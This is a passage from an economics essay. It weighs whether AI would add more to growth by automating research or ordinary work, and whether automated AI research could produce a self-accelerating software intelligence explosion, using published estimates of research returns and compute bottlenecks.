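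Growiec and colleagues' explanation is that researchers have lacked equipment. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between researchers and research capital, such as laboratories and computers, is 0.7 to 0.8. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace the other, and a value below 1 means that a shortage of one limits what more of the other can achieve. Patents are also an imperfect measure of research output, because firms may have become more willing to patent minor inventions. When Growiec and colleagues repeated the analysis using breakthrough patents and an adjusted version of TFP, the main results largely held.

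If research caused only part of past TFP growth, its elasticity must be lower. In Fernald and Jones's calculation, halving the growth due to research would reduce the elasticity from 0.38 to 0.19. Doubling research effort would then raise the level of technology by about 14 percent in the long run instead of 30 percent. The case that AI research will transform the economy is therefore weaker if research contributed less to past growth. Erdil and Barnett accept an elasticity of 0.3 for the sake of argument, which is higher than their own account of history implies.

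Barnett has replied to critics by distinguishing technological progress from R&D. He argues that progress also depends on infrastructure, tools and the labour of people who help invent, implement and spread new technology. These make it possible to run experiments and use the results outside the laboratory. On this view, even if technology explained nearly all growth, it wouldn't follow that explicit research did.

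This is a good argument against treating TFP growth and research output as the same thing, but it doesn't show that research's share is small. Producing a new semiconductor requires both research and a power grid. When both are necessary, there is no way to calculate how much of the result belongs to each. We can only ask how much output would increase with a little more of either, which is what the estimates of returns in the previous section were meant to measure.

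### Growth from machines taking over tasks

Jones and Tonetti approach the same history differently, treating production as a fixed list of tasks that firms can assign to people or machines. Farmers have always had to till the soil, for example, but they first did it by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a tractor that has satellite navigation. In the March 2026 version of the paper, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, so extra output from one task is a poor replacement for output from another. A firm that becomes infinitely good at some tasks is still held back by the rest, which Jones and Tonetti call weak links.

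A firm gives a task to machines once they can do it more cheaply than people. At the moment of the switch, the two cost the same, so switching adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti suggest, for example, that a graduate today would probably be only a little better at inverting matrices without a computer than a graduate in 1950.

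This leads to a new way of dividing up TFP growth:

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

Improvement here means the yearly rise in how much of a task one machine or one worker can do. Baseline growth combines people's improvement with everything else, such as better products. In US private business from 1950 to 2023, total factor productivity (TFP) grew by 1.2 percent a year, and capital's share of income averaged 0.35. Jones and Tonetti estimate that baseline growth was at most −0.1 percent a year and that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. On these estimates, machines account for all of the growth in TFP.

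The baseline figure depends on how quickly machines have taken over tasks. Jones and Tonetti start with growth in output per hour, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, which is 2.3 percent a year. When machines take over some tasks, workers can concentrate on the others, which raises output per hour even if nobody gets better at anything. With an elasticity of 0.3, this effect is 1.43 times the automation rate, the percentage of remaining human tasks that pass to machines each year. They put that rate at 1.7 percent, so the effect is 2.4 percent a year. Subtracting this from 2.3 percent gives the baseline figure of −0.1 percent a year.

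No official statistics record the automation rate, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list about 150 essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far machines had taken over each one at different dates. They warned in their January draft that this measurement was the weak point in the results, and the later robustness checks confirm it. If the true automation rate were half as high as estimated, the finding would be reversed, because machines would have improved only 0.1 points a year faster than people and baseline growth would account for nearly all TFP growth.

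In the thought experiment behind the paper's best-known result, Jones and Tonetti limit machines to the tasks they did in 1950 but let them improve at the same rate as in reality. TFP growth falls by 1.0 of its 1.2 percentage points a year, or 87 percent. As machines become extremely productive at a fixed set of tasks, those tasks make up a shrinking share of total costs, so further improvement adds little to growth. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023, compared with an actual share of 42 percent.

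Results for individual sectors are lower, partly because most of the data start in 1987 and the loss grows with time.

| Sector | Year in which automation is frozen | TFP growth lost |
|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950 | 87% |
| Agriculture | 1950 | 28% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987 | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1987 | 50% |
| Software | 1987 | 50% |
| Computers | 1987 | 20% |

The 87 percent loss of TFP growth also depends on the elasticity of substitution. The loss falls to 57 percent with an elasticity of 0.1 and rises to 134 percent with 0.5, meaning that TFP would have shrunk if automation had stopped. The January version of the paper by Jones and Tonetti reported the loss of "essentially all" TFP growth. In February, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) summarized the answer as "around half" of past economic growth, which is a broader measure than TFP. *Weak Links and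 Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post published in July, discusses a version of the paper with an elasticity of 0.2, which would put the loss between 57 and 87 percent on the March figures. Automation seems to have mattered a great deal, provided that the estimated automation rate is roughly right.

This thought experiment shows growth coming from machines doing ordinary work, but it is limited as evidence for Erdil and Barnett because it assumes that machines would have kept improving anyway. If machines had improved no faster than people after 1950, the second term in the same formula would be zero and TFP growth would have been −0.1 percent a year or less. Removing the improvement of machines therefore eliminates all the growth, while removing their spread to new tasks eliminates 87 percent of it. The two percentages add up to far more than 100 because each process depended on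 the other.

Research contributes much to the improvement of machines, but Jones and Tonetti's historical accounting has no term for research and can't be used to measure that contribution. A manufacturer of welding robots improves them through budgeted research, but also by learning from breakdowns and from making thousands of robots. The car company that invests in the robots then has to reorganize its assembly line. In the conventional accounts, the robots are capital, while the reorganization and much of the benefit from the research appear in TFP. "Automation" therefore includes some research, some investment and some of what Barnett calls complementary labour, so its 87 percent can't be compared with the 20 or 35 percent for research. In the paper's growth forecasts, ideas produced by research spending do drive the improvement of machines, but Jones and Tonetti assume this link and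 don't estimate it from the historical data.

The fixed list of tasks may also hide some of the effects of research. Jones and Tonetti treat new technology as new ways of doing old tasks. They considered adding new tasks but left that for future work because it made the model much more complicated. A tractor fits this scheme well, but an antibiotic or a television is harder to fit because it gives people something they couldn't have before. Product improvements like these would count as baseline growth, which Jones and Tonetti found to be close to zero or negative for private business. It would be surprising if 70 years of new products had added so little, though the official statistics Jones and Tonetti used may already have missed much of the products' value.

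### What output figures leave out

To measure growth, statisticians have to separate increases in output from increases in prices. This is fairly easy for standardized goods such as steel, but much harder for smartphones because, as RAND notes, a new one is both more capable and more expensive than the one it replaces. If statisticians treat too much of the higher price as inflation, they understate growth, and research probably contributes more to the growth they miss than to growth overall.

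As a hypothetical example, if official statistics missed 0.5 percentage points of growth a year and research caused all of it, research's contribution would rise from 0.4 points to 0.9. Growth in output per hour would rise from 1.9 percent to 2.4 percent, and research's share of it from 21 percent to about 38 percent, before counting any investment that followed. A large enough measurement error could therefore raise research's share as much as the adjustment for capital does.

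Growth accounts also omit the value of better health, and better price statistics wouldn't correct this. Suppose that each year a new drug gives a million people an extra year of healthy life, which each of them values at $100,000. The benefit is worth $100 billion a year. If the drug earns its maker $10 billion a year and most of the patients have retired, so that their better health adds little to output, GDP will include little more than a tenth of the benefit.

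Erdil and Barnett can fairly reply that they were writing about economic value, and that broad automation also has benefits that GDP leaves out. If AI let people work three days a week for the same income, GDP wouldn't count the extra leisure. GDP also excludes unpaid housework, so if a robot took over cooking and cleaning at home, GDP would include only what the robot cost.

Research is only one cause of the past improvement in health. People also live longer because of clean water, safer roads, better food and enough nurses. Medical discoveries save lives only when patients receive the treatments, and many patients in poor countries still don't receive treatments that are decades old. Putting a monetary value on longer lives would probably raise research's share of the total benefit, perhaps by a lot, but economists would still have to divide the credit for a vaccine between the researchers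 who discovered it and the people who manufacture it, keep it cold and bring it to remote villages.

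## Would the same automation add more in research or in ordinary work?

Erdil and Barnett argue in their Epoch AI article that if AI systems could do any job as well as a person, society would gain more by using them for ordinary work than for research. They think labour's output elasticity of 0.6 is probably about five times that of research. They add that the United States spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour.

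Automation would still add more in ordinary work than in research with a research elasticity of 0.3, a more generous value assumed for the sake of argument. Doubling the effective workforce in ordinary jobs would raise output by 52 percent. Doubling research effort would eventually raise it by 23 percent with an elasticity of 0.3, or by 9 percent with 0.12.

### How much faster research would have to grow

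Those figures assume that AI expands research and ordinary labour equally. If it expands research more, research adds more to output when

research elasticity × ln(multiple of research effort) > labour elasticity × ln(multiple of ordinary labour)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which suits large changes because growth compounds. On this scale, a fourfold rise is twice as much growth as a doubling, because it takes two doublings. Measured this way, research effort has to grow more than twice as fast as ordinary labour if the elasticity is 0.3, and more than five times as fast if it is 0.12.

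| If AI multiplies ordinary labour by | Research must multiply by more than (elasticity 0.3) | Research must multiply by more than (elasticity 0.12) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 1.5 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 32 |
| 10 | 100 | 100,000 |

Human researchers could not meet the larger requirements in any reasonable time. At the 4.2 percent yearly growth that Fernald and Jones used, a fourfold rise in the number of researchers takes about 34 years and a 32-fold rise more than 80. Computing power has grown much faster. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek 2023, since revised) cites an estimate that the total capacity of chips from Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, has doubled about every ten months for six years. If AI did the research and its numbers grew at that pace, a fourfold rise would take 20 months and a 32-fold rise a little over four years. But the same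 chips could also do ordinary work. Fast growth in computing power would make automation add more in research than in ordinary work only if much more of that power goes to research, or if AI can do research before it can do most other jobs.

The small share of past growth credited to research reflects both its elasticity and how fast research effort grew, so it doesn't settle whether the same automation would add more in research or in ordinary work. If research contributed 0.4 percentage points a year with an elasticity of 0.12, research effort must have grown by about 3.3 percent a year. If it had grown ten times as fast, research would have contributed 4 points with the same elasticity.

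Past shares would be even more misleading for ordinary work. Growth in output per hour leaves out the effect of adding hours, so ordinary labour appears in the accounts only through improved skills, at 0.3 points a year. That small figure doesn't imply that a large new supply of AI workers would do little for the economy. Erdil and Barnett sensibly use an elasticity to predict what those workers would add, and predictions for research should use one too. The historical share still matters as evidence about research's elasticity. The dispute over how much of TFP growth research caused is largely about whether that elasticity is closer to 0.12 or 0.3. An elasticity of 0.12 would require a 32-fold rise, compared with a fourfold rise at 0.3.

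### When AI workers are scarce

The 20-to-one spending ratio supports Erdil and Barnett less than it first appears to. It shows that the market for automated labour is huge, but it also means that a given number of AI workers would expand research by a much larger percentage than ordinary work. If the ratio of workers matches the ratio of spending, then adding AI workers equal to 1 percent of the ordinary workforce would increase ordinary labour by 1 percent if they all did ordinary work, or research labour by 20 percent if they all did research.

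The next table uses the same elasticities to calculate the eventual rise in output from either choice.

| AI workers as a share of the ordinary workforce | All in ordinary work | All in research (elasticity 0.12) | All in research (elasticity 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 2.2% | 5.6% |
| 10% | 5.9% | 14% | 39% |
| 100% | 52% | 44% | 149% |

Even on Erdil and Barnett's figures, the first AI workers would eventually add almost four times as much in research as in ordinary jobs. The advantage shrinks as more AI workers go into research. With an elasticity of 0.12, ordinary work adds more once AI workers equal about 73 percent of the ordinary workforce. With an elasticity of 0.3, that happens only when they outnumber it 18 to one. In practice, a sensible planner would split them between the two.

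This calculation overstates the advantage of automating research because it attributes the whole elasticity of research to researchers, although some of it comes from laboratories and equipment. If researchers' work accounts for only half, the fourfold advantage becomes twofold.

It also ignores delay. In the simple formula for research introduced earlier, a permanent rise in effort raises output gradually. At recent growth rates, about 3 percent of the remaining gain arrives each year, so half of the total gain takes about 23 years to arrive. At a discount rate of 7 percent a year, the delayed gain is worth only about 30 percent as much as the same gain received at once. That would cut a fourfold advantage to 1.2 and the roughly tenfold advantage with an elasticity of 0.3 to about 3. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the advantages would be about 2 and 5. So the case for ordinary work is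 weaker when AI labour is scarce than when it is abundant, unless one cares mostly about the next few years.

### What research could add by 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, shows how much the time horizon matters. It compares three possible paths to 2030 without assigning them probabilities. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30 percent of the economy's tasks by then and more than doubles productivity on each. GDP is 32.4 percent higher than it would have been without AI, but the stock of ideas is only 0.61 percent higher. In the middle scenario, the figures are 8.3 and 0.20 percent.

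Much of the large gap between the two effects comes from how the model treats research. In the model, AI gives research no special boost, and research receives the same share of GDP with or without AI, so research input also rises by about 32 percent in the extreme scenario. With an elasticity of about 0.35, this increase would eventually raise the stock of ideas by 10 percent, but very little of that gain would come by 2030.

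For research to match the rise in GDP, the stock of ideas would have to stand 32 percent above its normal path after four years. Under the same equations, research input would have to jump immediately to about eight times its normal level and stay there. Given unlimited time, 2.2 times the normal level would be enough. An eightfold increase is far outside the paper's scenarios, but well within the range expected by people who foresee a software feedback loop.

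Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of the innovation effect a likely lower bound because they leave out some of the feedback between research and automation. In particular, better ideas in their model don't make AI more capable. The model assumes improvements in AI instead, and they say these assumptions can be read as already including the gains from AI improving itself. If AI research produced those improvements, some of the 32 percent would also be due to research. The paper therefore compares the effect of using more capable AI with the effect of a larger general research budget. It doesn't measure how much AI research contributes.

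The speed of research gains is also uncertain because, as Trammell and Korinek point out, Bloom and colleagues estimated only the ratio between the exponent on research effort and β. Ten times as much research initially makes progress ten times as fast if the exponents are 1 and 3, but only 26 percent faster if they are 0.1 and 0.3. Both versions eventually raise the level of technology 2.15-fold, but the second takes much longer. Some growth models also limit the rate of progress, perhaps because experiments have to be done in sequence. If the limit is low enough, even an enormous AI research workforce would achieve little more than a large human one.

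### Higher output or faster growth?

The comparison so far has been of one-off increases in labour or research, but automation can also change how fast the economy grows from then on. That effect depends on how complete the automation is. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones study an economy whose tasks are poor substitutes for one another, as Jones and Tonetti later did. When AI takes over one batch of ordinary tasks, people can concentrate on the rest. Output rises, and growth then returns to its previous rate.

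If AI instead automates a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, the gain recurs and the economy can sustain a higher growth rate than it otherwise would. In one of the simulations by Aghion and colleagues, workers still earn about two-thirds of income even as their share of tasks shrinks towards zero, because those tasks still limit total output.

The same pace of automation would add less to growth in research than in ordinary work. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between tasks, automating 7 percent of the remaining tasks each year makes effective labour grow by an extra 10 percent a year. In ordinary work, this would eventually raise output growth by about 10 percentage points a year, provided that investment kept up. In research, the same increase in effective effort would, with a β of 3, raise TFP growth by 3.3 percentage points a year, and output growth by about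 5.6 points once investment followed. These rates are far above any in history, but the ratio of roughly two to one would also hold at slower rates.

Complete automation of ordinary work has a stronger effect because machines can then build more machines without human labor. In a hypothetical economy, each $100 of machines produces $30 of goods a year. If investors put half of that output into new machines and $5 of machines wear out, the stock of machines grows by 10 percent a year and can keep growing at that rate even if nobody invents anything. If machines also become 2 percent more productive every year, the stock will be growing by 25 percent a year after 35 years. The growth rate keeps rising, although it is finite at every date. Aghion and colleagues call this a "Type I" growth explosion.

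Natural resources could prevent this acceleration and still leave growth very fast. Trammell and Korinek apply the steady-state rule used earlier, in which growth in output equals growth in technology divided by one minus capital's share of income. With capital's share at 33 percent, technology growing by 1 percent a year supports output growth of 1.5 percent. If machines did all the work and natural resources received 5 percent of income, capital would receive 95 percent, and the same progress would support growth of 20 percent a year. Some authors would call that explosive, but the rate would stay constant. In this version, broad automation greatly increases the effect of each improvement in technology on output, but growth would eventually stop without any improvements.

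Automating only research has a wider range of possible outcomes. When people do the research and β is 3, technology can in the long run grow only a third as fast as the population. If machines did the research, effort could grow with the stock of machines, which grows with the whole economy. Its growth rate would be that of technology plus that of the population, so

3 × growth in technology = growth in technology + population growth

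and technology would grow at half the rate of population instead of a third. Population growth of 1 percent a year would then support technological progress of 0.5 percent instead of 0.33. That is a modest lasting change for such a dramatic invention. Before growth settled at this rate, however, technology could advance much faster while investors moved computing power into research. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could support about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human ones, if AI software matched the brain's ability and efficiency.

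For automated research alone to make growth keep accelerating, β must be less than 1. Each doubling of technology then less than doubles the effort needed for the next advance, while the larger economy can supply twice as many machines to do the research. Aghion and colleagues derive an equivalent condition. If it holds, their equations imply infinite output at a finite date, a "Type II" explosion, though some physical limit would intervene first. For the economy as a whole, the evidence suggests that β is above 1. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu that implies a β of about 1.7, much lower than 3. The estimate allows for a fall in the average ability of researchers as their numbers grew, which wouldn't happen with copies of one excellent AI researcher. β may be below 1 in some individual fields.

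The condition becomes easier to meet if AI also automates ordinary production. Better technology raises output, which pays for more machines, which can do more research. When machines do all the research, Trammell and Korinek's equations imply that growth keeps accelerating if

1 / (1 − capital's elasticity in ordinary production) > β

With a β of 3 and fully automated research, capital's elasticity has to exceed two-thirds for growth to accelerate, compared with about 0.4 today. If machines did all ordinary work and capital's elasticity rose to 0.95, an elasticity of just over 0.15 for machines in research would be enough. On these numbers, automating ordinary work does more to make accelerating growth possible than automating research does.

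This result depends on machines being fairly good substitutes for people in both sectors. If tasks are weak links, the few that only people can do would hold growth back until AI could do them too. Aghion and colleagues also found that growth could explode even if neither sector were fully automated. In an annotated copy of the chapter, Charles Jones has since marked one step of the published proof as wrong and referred readers to a correct proof by Trammell.

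Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production would almost certainly raise growth dramatically, while automating research would speed up the transformation but might not cause it alone. This supports Erdil and Barnett's view of the lasting effects. But automated researchers could help develop the robots and software needed to automate everything else, so even a temporary burst of research could have permanent effects by making broad automation arrive sooner.

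### Growth through reinvestment

Erdil, Barnett and several colleagues modelled the reinvestment they expect from broad automation in *GATE* (2025), a simulation published by Epoch AI. In the model, investment buys computing power, which is used to develop and run more capable AI. AI then takes over more of the economy's tasks, output rises, and investors have more to spend on computing power and other capital. Investment responds to conditions within the model, but adjustment costs slow it. For example, a country that tried to build ten years' worth of data centres in one year would pay much more for each one.

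Reinvestment makes the case for broad automation more precise than a comparison of elasticities can. A one-time increase in labour raises output once, whereas reinvestment can keep expanding the supply of AI workers. That expansion requires enough power stations, chip factories and buyers for what the AI workers produce, but not a brilliant new idea at each stage.

*GATE* includes research alongside broad automation, through better algorithms and a semi-endogenous account of innovation. Users can enter their own assumptions in Epoch AI's interactive version, such as that algorithms will improve quickly or that progress will come mostly from more chips, and see what follows from them, though the results don't show which assumptions are right.

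### Who would pay for automated research?

Companies will decide where to use AI by what they can earn, which may differ greatly from what the economy gains. On the earlier estimates, companies receive only about a third of what their research adds to growth, so they have much less reason to assign scarce AI workers to it. If research has an elasticity of 0.12, then at a 7 percent discount rate the first AI researchers would be worth only about 40 percent as much to a company as the same workers in ordinary jobs. With an elasticity of 0.3, they would be worth about the same in either role.

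Erdil and Barnett expect AI companies to prioritize office work. They think software agents that can browse the internet, use commercial programs and do standard office tasks will be more profitable for the foreseeable future than models built to help scientists at the level of a Nobel laureate. Customers already buy a great deal of office work, and an employer can see within weeks whether an agent has done it.

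Faster research could also make research less profitable. An inventor earns high profits only until someone invents something better. If a new product brings in $200 million a year and stays ahead for ten years, it earns $2 billion. If AI helps rivals overtake it in two years, it earns $400 million. Companies would still invest if AI cut the cost of developing the product by the same proportion, but the cost might not fall that far if research still includes a slow stage that needs people. Aghion and colleagues construct an example in which machines do the first stage of each innovation and people do the second. As machines make innovations follow one another almost instantly, people have no reason to invest in the second stage, and growth dwindles. This is an extreme case, and governments and charities could fund the human stage without expecting a profit, as they already do in much of science.

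AI developers have stronger reasons than most companies to automate their own research. If a developer spends $20 billion a year on computing power to serve its customers, an algorithm that cuts this need by 10 percent saves $2 billion a year, starting as soon as engineers install it. The developer can test the algorithm on its own systems and keep the details secret, so it retains more of the gain than a drug company whose rivals can study an approved medicine. Its researchers are also expensive, which gives it another reason to automate their work. Spillovers still occur when employees change jobs or competitors find the same method, but the average return on research across the economy probably understates AI developers' incentive to automate theirs.

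Aghion and colleagues speculate that if AI makes published inventions easy to copy, inventors may stop applying for patents, which require them to publish how an invention works. Secrecy would strengthen the private incentive to do research but slow the spread of its results. AI developers could then devote a lot of computing power to research that benefits the wider economy mainly through the products they sell.

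A government that fears falling behind a rival may put AI into weapons research even if the same systems would add more to output in hospitals and warehouses. Military competition could therefore push research effort well above the level that commercial returns would justify. It is much harder to say how much growth would follow, because Fieldhouse and Mertens could establish little about past defence research.

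## Can AI that does its own research keep speeding up?

AI developers have strong commercial reasons to automate their own research, but doing so wouldn't guarantee that progress keeps speeding up. Many technologies help improve themselves. Engineers use computers to design better chips, for example, yet the chip industry has needed more and more researchers to keep up its pace. AI would be different only if the software feedback loop were strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in hardware or human researchers.

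### The condition for acceleration

Suppose a developer has automated all its research, and its AI researchers find a way to halve the computing power they need for any task. The same chips can now run twice as many AI researchers. But the easiest improvements are gone, so the next doubling of efficiency will take more work than the last. Progress speeds up if the next doubling takes less than twice as much work, and slows down if it takes more.

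The ideas production function introduced earlier makes this precise. With an exponent λ on research effort, which allows for duplicated work, it is

g = c × S^λ / A^β

Here A is the efficiency of the developer's software and g is its growth rate. Because AI does all the research, research effort S is proportional to A. Writing S = k × A gives

g = c × k^λ × A^(λ − β)

The growth rate rises with A only if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ / β is called the returns to research. This ratio is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

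If λ is 1 and β is 0.7, the next doubling of efficiency takes 1.62 times as much work as the last one. Twice as many AI researchers finish it in 81 percent of the time, and each later doubling takes less time than the one before. If β is 1.2, the next doubling takes 2.3 times as much work, so twice as many AI researchers need 15 percent more time to finish it. Progress would then slow even though AI did all the research.

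The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring about an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues, however, that full automation isn't enough for one if returns diminish too steeply or some other input runs short.

The formula also treats better AI as more researchers who are equally good. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, therefore says the formula describes an efficiency explosion, not an intelligence explosion. He thinks it may still give a lower bound on what could happen, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

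### Estimates of the returns to research

When progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If both triple every year, r is 1. If efficiency grows ninefold while research effort triples, r is 2, because nine is three squared.

The 2024 survey *Estimating Idea Production*, by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, estimates r at 0.83 for computer chess. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares that estimate with later figures. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, puts r between 1 and 4 and concludes that feedback from AI doing its own research could overcome diminishing returns. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a central value of 1.2. Anson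 Ho and Parker Whitfill also estimated r in a 2025 article for Epoch AI.

| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields of software | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

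Most of the central values are above 1, but only the language-model estimate has a statistical range that excludes values below 1. The table also contains less independent evidence than it seems to, because both Forethought papers, according to Davidson and Houlden, draw heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. In their Epoch AI article, Erdil and Barnett interpret the earlier estimates to mean that an acceleration is about as likely as not if researchers' effort is the only input to research, but they don't believe it is the only input.

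Estimates of r depend heavily on how we measure research effort. Suppose efficiency triples every year, a common estimate for training language models. OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year after late 2022, which would put r at 1.3. If we count experimental compute as a second research input and weight the two by cost, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year and r falls just below 1. If we instead count research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector, which grew by only about 23 percent a year, r rises to 5.3. None of these is obviously the right measure. A developer benefits from ideas published elsewhere, so its own staff numbers may overstate how fast the relevant research grew.

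*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives several other reasons why estimates of r may be wrong. Existing estimates measure the efficiency of training AI, but the number of AI researchers a developer can run depends on the efficiency of running trained AI. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after the main training run, which would make the true r higher. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing quickly. If some of the apparent software progress was possible only because of that growth, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips.

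### Unlimited researchers with limited computing power

AI researchers, whether human or artificial, test most of their ideas by training models. These experiments use much more computing power than the final training runs for the models the public uses. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went on final training runs. If ideas become abundant but the computing power to test them stays scarce, developers will have far more ideas than they can test.

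Economists can represent this with a formula in which researchers and experimental compute only partly replace each other:

research input = [s × L^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − s) × E^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

L and E are the amounts of research labour and experimental compute, as multiples of their starting levels. The researchers' starting share of costs is s, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If E stays at 1 while L grows without limit, and σ is below 1, the first term shrinks to zero. Research input then can't exceed

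(1 − s)^(σ/(σ − 1))

Erdil and Barnett take an elasticity of 0.7 from a study of US manufacturing by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval, which makes the exponent −7/3. If researchers initially account for half of costs, the maximum is 2^(7/3), or about 5. If they account for a third, the maximum is 1.5^(7/3), or about 2.6. The lower share may be more realistic, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models.

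| Number of researchers, as a multiple of today's | Research input if researchers start with half of costs | Research input if researchers start with a third |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Unlimited | 5.0 | 2.6 |

A thousandfold increase in the number of researchers is plausible. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computing power for running AI could support between 2 million and 200 million expert-level AI researchers, if each needs about as much computing power as today's systems. Leading AI companies employ thousands of human researchers. With an elasticity of 0.7, replacing thousands with millions would still make research only two to five times as productive.

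The limit also weakens the feedback loop well before research input reaches it, because each extra researcher adds less as experiments become scarcer. Progress then accelerates only if r multiplied by the elasticity of research input with respect to researchers exceeds 1. At the start, that elasticity equals researchers' share of costs, so r has to exceed 2 if the share is half and 3 if it is a third. Even when r is 3 and researchers start with half of costs, the acceleration ends once software is about five times as efficient. Epoch AI's article gives a similar result without showing the calculation, saying that at an elasticity of 0.7 the acceleration ends after less than a tenfold improvement. The improvement would stay below tenfold for nearly all the published values of r, but would be about 13-fold at the top of Eth and Davidson's range.

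But this calculation assumes that better algorithms don't reduce the computing power experiments need. Eth and Davidson point out that algorithmic improvements have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient. If each doubling of efficiency lets a developer run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many useful experiments on the same chips, the two inputs grow together. Progress then accelerates if r is greater than 1, as before, whatever the elasticity of substitution. So the most important question is how many useful experiments a fixed stock of chips can run as AI improves.

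### Is 0.7 the right figure for AI research?

Oberfield and Raval studied how factories combine workers with machines. A factory needs people to operate or maintain its equipment, and its physical products usually take a certain amount of machine time to make. AI researchers have more freedom to change what they do. If computing power is short, they can spend longer choosing experiments, look for errors in code or reanalyse old results. But a researcher with no means of testing ideas could be less useful than a factory worker with too few machines. The elasticity for AI research could therefore be higher or lower than 0.7. Applying the factory estimate to a thousandfold increase in researchers also means extrapolating far beyond the differences in wages and equipment found among factories.

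Growiec and colleagues provide some closer evidence for a figure of about 0.7, with an estimate of 0.7 to 0.8 for researchers and research equipment across the whole US economy. Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that they know of no good estimate for AI research itself. They point out that, among the kinds of software they compared, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, each at about three- to fourfold a year. This is weak evidence for a bottleneck, as they partly concede, because AI companies were also hiring quickly in those years. They add that software libraries, coding tools and laboratory equipment have already automated much research work without causing an explosion of discoveries. This suggests that partial automation has limited effects, but it is less informative about what would happen if AI could do everything a researcher does.

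In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity for AI companies directly, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They used changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power, and got opposite answers from two versions of the analysis. Tadepalli reports both. When Whitfill and Wu counted all research computing power as the input, the elasticity was 2.58 (standard error 0.34). A value above 1 means that researchers can replace computing power well enough to remove the ceiling on research input. When they instead counted experiments at the scale of the largest models, it was −0.10 (standard error 0.18). Since a true elasticity can't be negative, it is probably close to zero in this version, which would mean that extra researchers add almost nothing without extra experiments.

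The two versions differ in what counts as a useful experiment. Suppose a developer has enough chips for 100 experiments, each at one-hundredth the scale of its best model. If algorithms become ten times as efficient, the developer could repeat the old experiments with a tenth of the computing power. But it would also use the new algorithms to train a better model on all its chips. If only experiments at one-hundredth of that model's scale are informative, the developer can still run just 100 of them. Efficiency reduces the computing power needed for the experiments and the final training run in the same proportion, so Eth and Davidson's reply doesn't help in this case.

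Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on this point as mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, but researchers have also predicted the performance of large models from very small ones, and AI might learn to do this better. I think Whitfill and Wu's results are inconclusive, as do Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu.

Ho and Whitfill call for better evidence in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power for experiments, then compare how much progress they make. Because this would be expensive, the companies could use AI agents in place of the extra people. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers,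 twice the computing power, or both.

A test that only doubled the number of researchers might not show whether the elasticity of substitution is low or high. If researchers start at half of costs, doubling them raises research input by 38 percent with an elasticity of 0.7 and by 47 percent with an elasticity of 2.58. Research progress is hard to measure, so a company could easily miss that difference. With ten times as many researchers, research input would rise 2.4-fold at the lower elasticity and 4.6-fold at the higher one. AI agents would make a test that large much more practical.

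### Algorithms that depend on scale

Computing power could also limit the loop because the benefit of some algorithmic improvements depends on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older model designs with and without certain innovations, then extrapolated the differences to the largest models. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. According to Tadepalli, 2,700-fold of this came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. Dividing the total by that figure leaves a gain of only about 2.6-fold, or roughly 9 percent a year, that would have helped models of any size.

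For example, Chan and colleagues note that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when developers have a lot of computing power for training and fairly small ones when they don't. If it had been invented in 2012, when developers had less computing power, it would have brought much smaller gains than it does now.

Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show why this matters:

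capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

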